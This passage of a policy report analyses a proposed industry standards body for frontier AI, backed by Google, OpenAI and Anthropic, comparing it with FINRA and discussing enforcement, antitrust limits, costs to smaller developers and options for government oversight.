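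Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could offer a model in the United States only if it had passed them. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write its own in secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Hassabis wanted most of the board to be independent and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a government agency like the one that regulates aviation. But Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all supported outside testing and a body that could limit access to dangerous models, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported two days later.

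The administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Developers wanted clearer rules after the government's improvised restrictions on new models that summer.

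The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026), Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved, so the three companies went ahead without the government supervisor they had wanted.

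OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would have four main tasks:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- turn companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
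- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group had not decided who could join or whether the Authority would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some in the group doubted that the center had enough resources. Stan noted that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers either.

金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming the Authority's chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR. Appointing her would bring expertise but also a conflict of interest, because the Authority would set the qualifications for organisations like METR and its competitors.

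By early December 2026, the companies had not announced a launch. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the White House Accord, which commits them to hiring auditors but does not define who is qualified.

### How FINRA works

The United States has regulated its financial markets partly through private organisations since 1934. One of them, FINRA, has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, which comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

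To rewrite a rule, FINRA publishes a proposal for public comment, and the SEC then decides whether to approve it. Thomas reports that this often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. An AI authority could use the same two tracks, updating a test question immediately but waiting for approval before changing the pass mark.

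FINRA examines its members and investigates suspected breaches. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Supervision has not always prevented misconduct. In 1994 economists found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more for many shares, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 instead of $125. The SEC responded by requiring more public representation on the board of FINRA's predecessor, which was responsible for policing these dealers.

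FINRA's powers also face constitutional challenges. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give government power to a private body unless a public agency keeps control. FINRA was trying to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage, through a fast-track procedure. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, but it let the proceedings continue.

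A compulsory AI authority that could bar companies from the market would face the same problem. It might have to wait for an agency's review before barring a company, even when the company's model was causing harm. Congress could avoid this delay by letting the agency order emergency shutdowns itself. The doctrine would be less of a problem for a voluntary authority, because expelled companies could still sell their models.

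### What optional membership costs

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerages | Voluntary testing at first, then a condition of entering the US market | Undecided, with no law to compel anyone |
| Government's role | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | Federal oversight and help with testing | No oversight |
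| Checks | Examines firms and investigates them | Tests models before release | Supports outside testing, and may test models itself |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Not set out |
| Board | Majority independent of industry | Majority independent | Undecided |

A voluntary body cannot make a company pay more than its membership is worth. Suppose a safety rule would cost a developer $100 million in delayed sales, and the Authority detects half of all breaches. A fine has to exceed $200 million to make breaking the rule unprofitable on average. But if membership is worth $50 million to the developer, it will resign rather than pay more than that. The expected penalty is then at most $25 million, so the developer does better by breaking the rule. FINRA can impose larger fines because a brokerage that resigns has to give up its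 business.

Members could solve part of this problem by contract. Each could put $250 million into an account controlled by an independent trustee, and lose the money if it broke a rule. A member that resigned would not get its deposit back. But the companies would have to agree to this before they knew who would break the rules first, and nothing would force a reluctant competitor to join.

Customers and insurers could also make membership more valuable by demanding it. California's S.B. 53 might help too, because the state could sue a member that wrote the Authority's rules into its safety framework and then broke them. But the fines are small, and the member could rewrite its framework.

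Outsiders would also have less protection without a supervising agency. The SEC invites public comment on FINRA's proposed rules and can reject a rule that favours large firms. The Authority could publish its draft rules and appoint an independent appeals panel, but its founders could later change those arrangements.

### Problems the Authority could ease

Late incident reports are probably the easiest problem to solve. The Authority could require members to warn affected organisations within 72 hours, the limit New York sets for reports to the state. OpenAI took 29 days to warn Australia. Reporting an incident costs a company far less than delaying a model, so even a modest penalty might be enough to make members comply. The Authority could also collect reports of near misses and share them without naming the company, as aviation does.

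Common tests would also be useful. The Authority could require members to use the same baseline, number of attempts and kind of volunteers when measuring how much a model helps novices. Buyers and officials could then compare results, even if members disagreed about how much risk was acceptable.

Test results can be comparable and still be wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that there is no settled science for assessing frontier AI, and that a certificate can go out of date when a system changes. A pass from the Authority might give buyers more confidence than the test deserves. Publishing the test methods and the uncertainty in each result would reduce that risk.

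Qualifications for auditors would fill the gap in the Accord, but they may arrive late. The Accord's signatories have promised to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, but the Authority may not exist by then. Its standards would then have to cover auditors already at work, some of whom might not meet them.

The Authority would also have its own conflict of interest, because it would probably depend on money from the companies whose auditors it certified. The Council compares industry-funded evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it. It recommends that only neutral, non-industry money fund the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Industry could pay for shared testing equipment. This division is sensible because equipment costs more than having a few experts write definitions.

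### Developers outside the Authority

The working group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models. 李 reports that the standards could cover these developers later if their models became capable enough. But without a law, a developer could refuse, leaving members to bear the cost of testing while competitors released similar models sooner.

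Foreign developers have even less reason to join. On 17 July, three days after Hassabis published his proposal, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American systems. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why China would heed an American standards body. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allied governments to be reluctant to accept a body funded by American companies.

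Open-weight models would be a problem even for a compulsory body. A US law could stop American cloud companies from offering a model that had failed the body's tests, but anyone could still download it from a foreign website and run it privately. Once the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall every copy. Testing before release therefore matters most for open-weight models, which a voluntary American body is least likely to get to test.

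The Authority might not work quickly either. Its three founders want common standards, but each already has its own thresholds and tests and would save money if the others adopted them. The Frontier Model Forum took 20 months to produce an agreement on sharing information. At that pace, an authority that opened in January 2027 would reach its first comparable agreement in September 2028.

### When may competitors agree on safety rules?

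Antitrust law limits what the Authority could do. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that loses a private antitrust lawsuit normally pays three times the damage it caused.

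The risk depends mainly on how far an agreement replaces each company's own decisions about its products. The table gives a rough guide for agreements that no statute authorises.

| Agreement between developers | Likely antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same test and publish the results | Low | Each company still decides what to release |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Low | Companies need not reveal prices or commercial plans |
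| Refuse to release models that fail a common test | Moderate | Competitors jointly limit what customers can buy |
| Test one another's unreleased models | Moderate to high | Companies may learn competitors' plans and launch dates |
| Delay all new models or limit training | High | Competitors jointly restrict output |
| Charge the same price for safety features | Very high | This is price-fixing |

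*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has proposed that companies, including several Chinese ones, test one another's models before release. An independent laboratory would carry less antitrust risk than testing by competitors. It could tell competitors about a newly discovered danger without revealing the model's planned launch date or its other capabilities.

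An agreement between competitors can be illegal even if its motive is good. In the 1970s an American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not let companies argue that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down would have a stronger safety argument than the engineers, but a court might still rule that only Congress could grant an exception for safety.

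Companies can also use a common standard to avoid competing on safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The carmakers could clean exhaust better than the law required, but had agreed not to compete on doing so. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers could reduce this risk by making every rule a minimum and leaving members free to do more.

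The way a committee adopts a rule can also create antitrust liability. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the association behind an influential American safety code and vote to keep plastic pipe out of the code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the largest of these manufacturers could be liable under antitrust law. If the Authority's founders chose tests that open-weight models could not pass, they would need evidence that the tests measured a real danger.

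A 2004 US law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge their standards work by the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government is liable only for actual damages, not triple. To qualify, the body must be open, balance different interests, offer appeals and work by consensus. An authority controlled by three companies might not qualify, and the law doesn't protect the companies that take part. Broader participation would make the Authority legally safer but would probably also slow it down.

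Government encouragement protects companies only partly. The Trump administration invited companies to sign the Accord and would be unlikely to prosecute them for following it, but state attorneys general, private companies and a later administration could still sue.

A statute would give developers more legal security. Thomas argues that FINRA can coordinate competitors' conduct without antitrust liability because Congress wrote self-regulation into law. But even a statute may not protect every decision. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to an outside dealer without giving the dealer a hearing. No agency had the power to review the exchange's order. An AI authority would be safer from antitrust claims if an agency could review its individual decisions as well as its rules.

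### Would common rules burden smaller developers?

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks "who writes them" and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Gomez competes with these developers, but his questions are fair because nobody outside the working group had a vote on its plans.

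Fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. If testing and record-keeping cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.2% of revenue at a company earning $10 billion and 10% at one earning $200 million. A 30-day wait could also hurt a company with one product more than a company with several.

Thomas thinks this problem is less serious in AI than in stockbroking, since frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power. Most companies at the frontier do face costs like that, but a company that finds a cheaper way to reach it would spend less. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups and universities. But his threshold depends on what a model can do, so it could cover a small company with an unusually good model.

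Even exempt companies could be at a disadvantage. Hassabis expects the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, and large customers might start to demand it. A company whose model was safe but less capable could then lose sales because it wasn't required to take the tests. The Authority could avoid this by letting exempt companies take the tests voluntarily, setting fees in proportion to revenue and giving smaller developers seats on the committees that choose the benchmarks.

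### How much government does it need?

Thomas argues for binding rules in Lawfare, a legal publication. Under the proposal, Congress would create a new agency and require every company above certain thresholds to join an industry body, which could be the existing Frontier Model Forum. Each company would have a board seat alongside independent directors, and the agency would have the final say on rules and penalties. If a model scored too high on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to pass further tests before release. The industry body could suspend a model released without them, and the agency could sue if the body did nothing.

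This design would stop companies from resigning to avoid a fine. Its main weakness is that the authority might have only about a dozen members. FINRA can discipline one of its 3,000 firms with little effect on its own budget, but an AI body might depend on one member for a large share of its money and expertise. Thomas acknowledges that a small membership concentrates power, and recommends strong independent directors and protection for whistleblowers.

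Thomas also considers this the most politically viable path to regulation, but the administration's draft order failed in the summer even though the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX had praised Hassabis's similar plan. A statute would also need the support of Congress.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favourable to voluntary rules. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the Accord a positive step in many ways and a path towards a self-regulatory standard, but says it leaves questions unanswered. These comments are about the Accord and do not endorse the Authority, but the same reasoning could support it, because companies can abandon a bad voluntary rule without waiting for Congress to repeal it.

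Others want rules that are independent of both the companies and the president. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. A president who controlled the supervising agency could use it to favour some developers over others, and the export directive against Anthropic lends this concern some support. The agency's independence would therefore matter as much as the Authority's.

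In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, emphasises the need to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. Voluntary membership is a poor way to do this when a safety rule would force a company to give up a major release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. Bogen wants companies to have a duty to fix the problems that testers find.

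Congress could make some cooperation mandatory without creating a full regulator. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. If it passed, the Authority could write the standards for evaluators, and the law would guarantee the evaluators access, including at companies that had refused to join the Authority.
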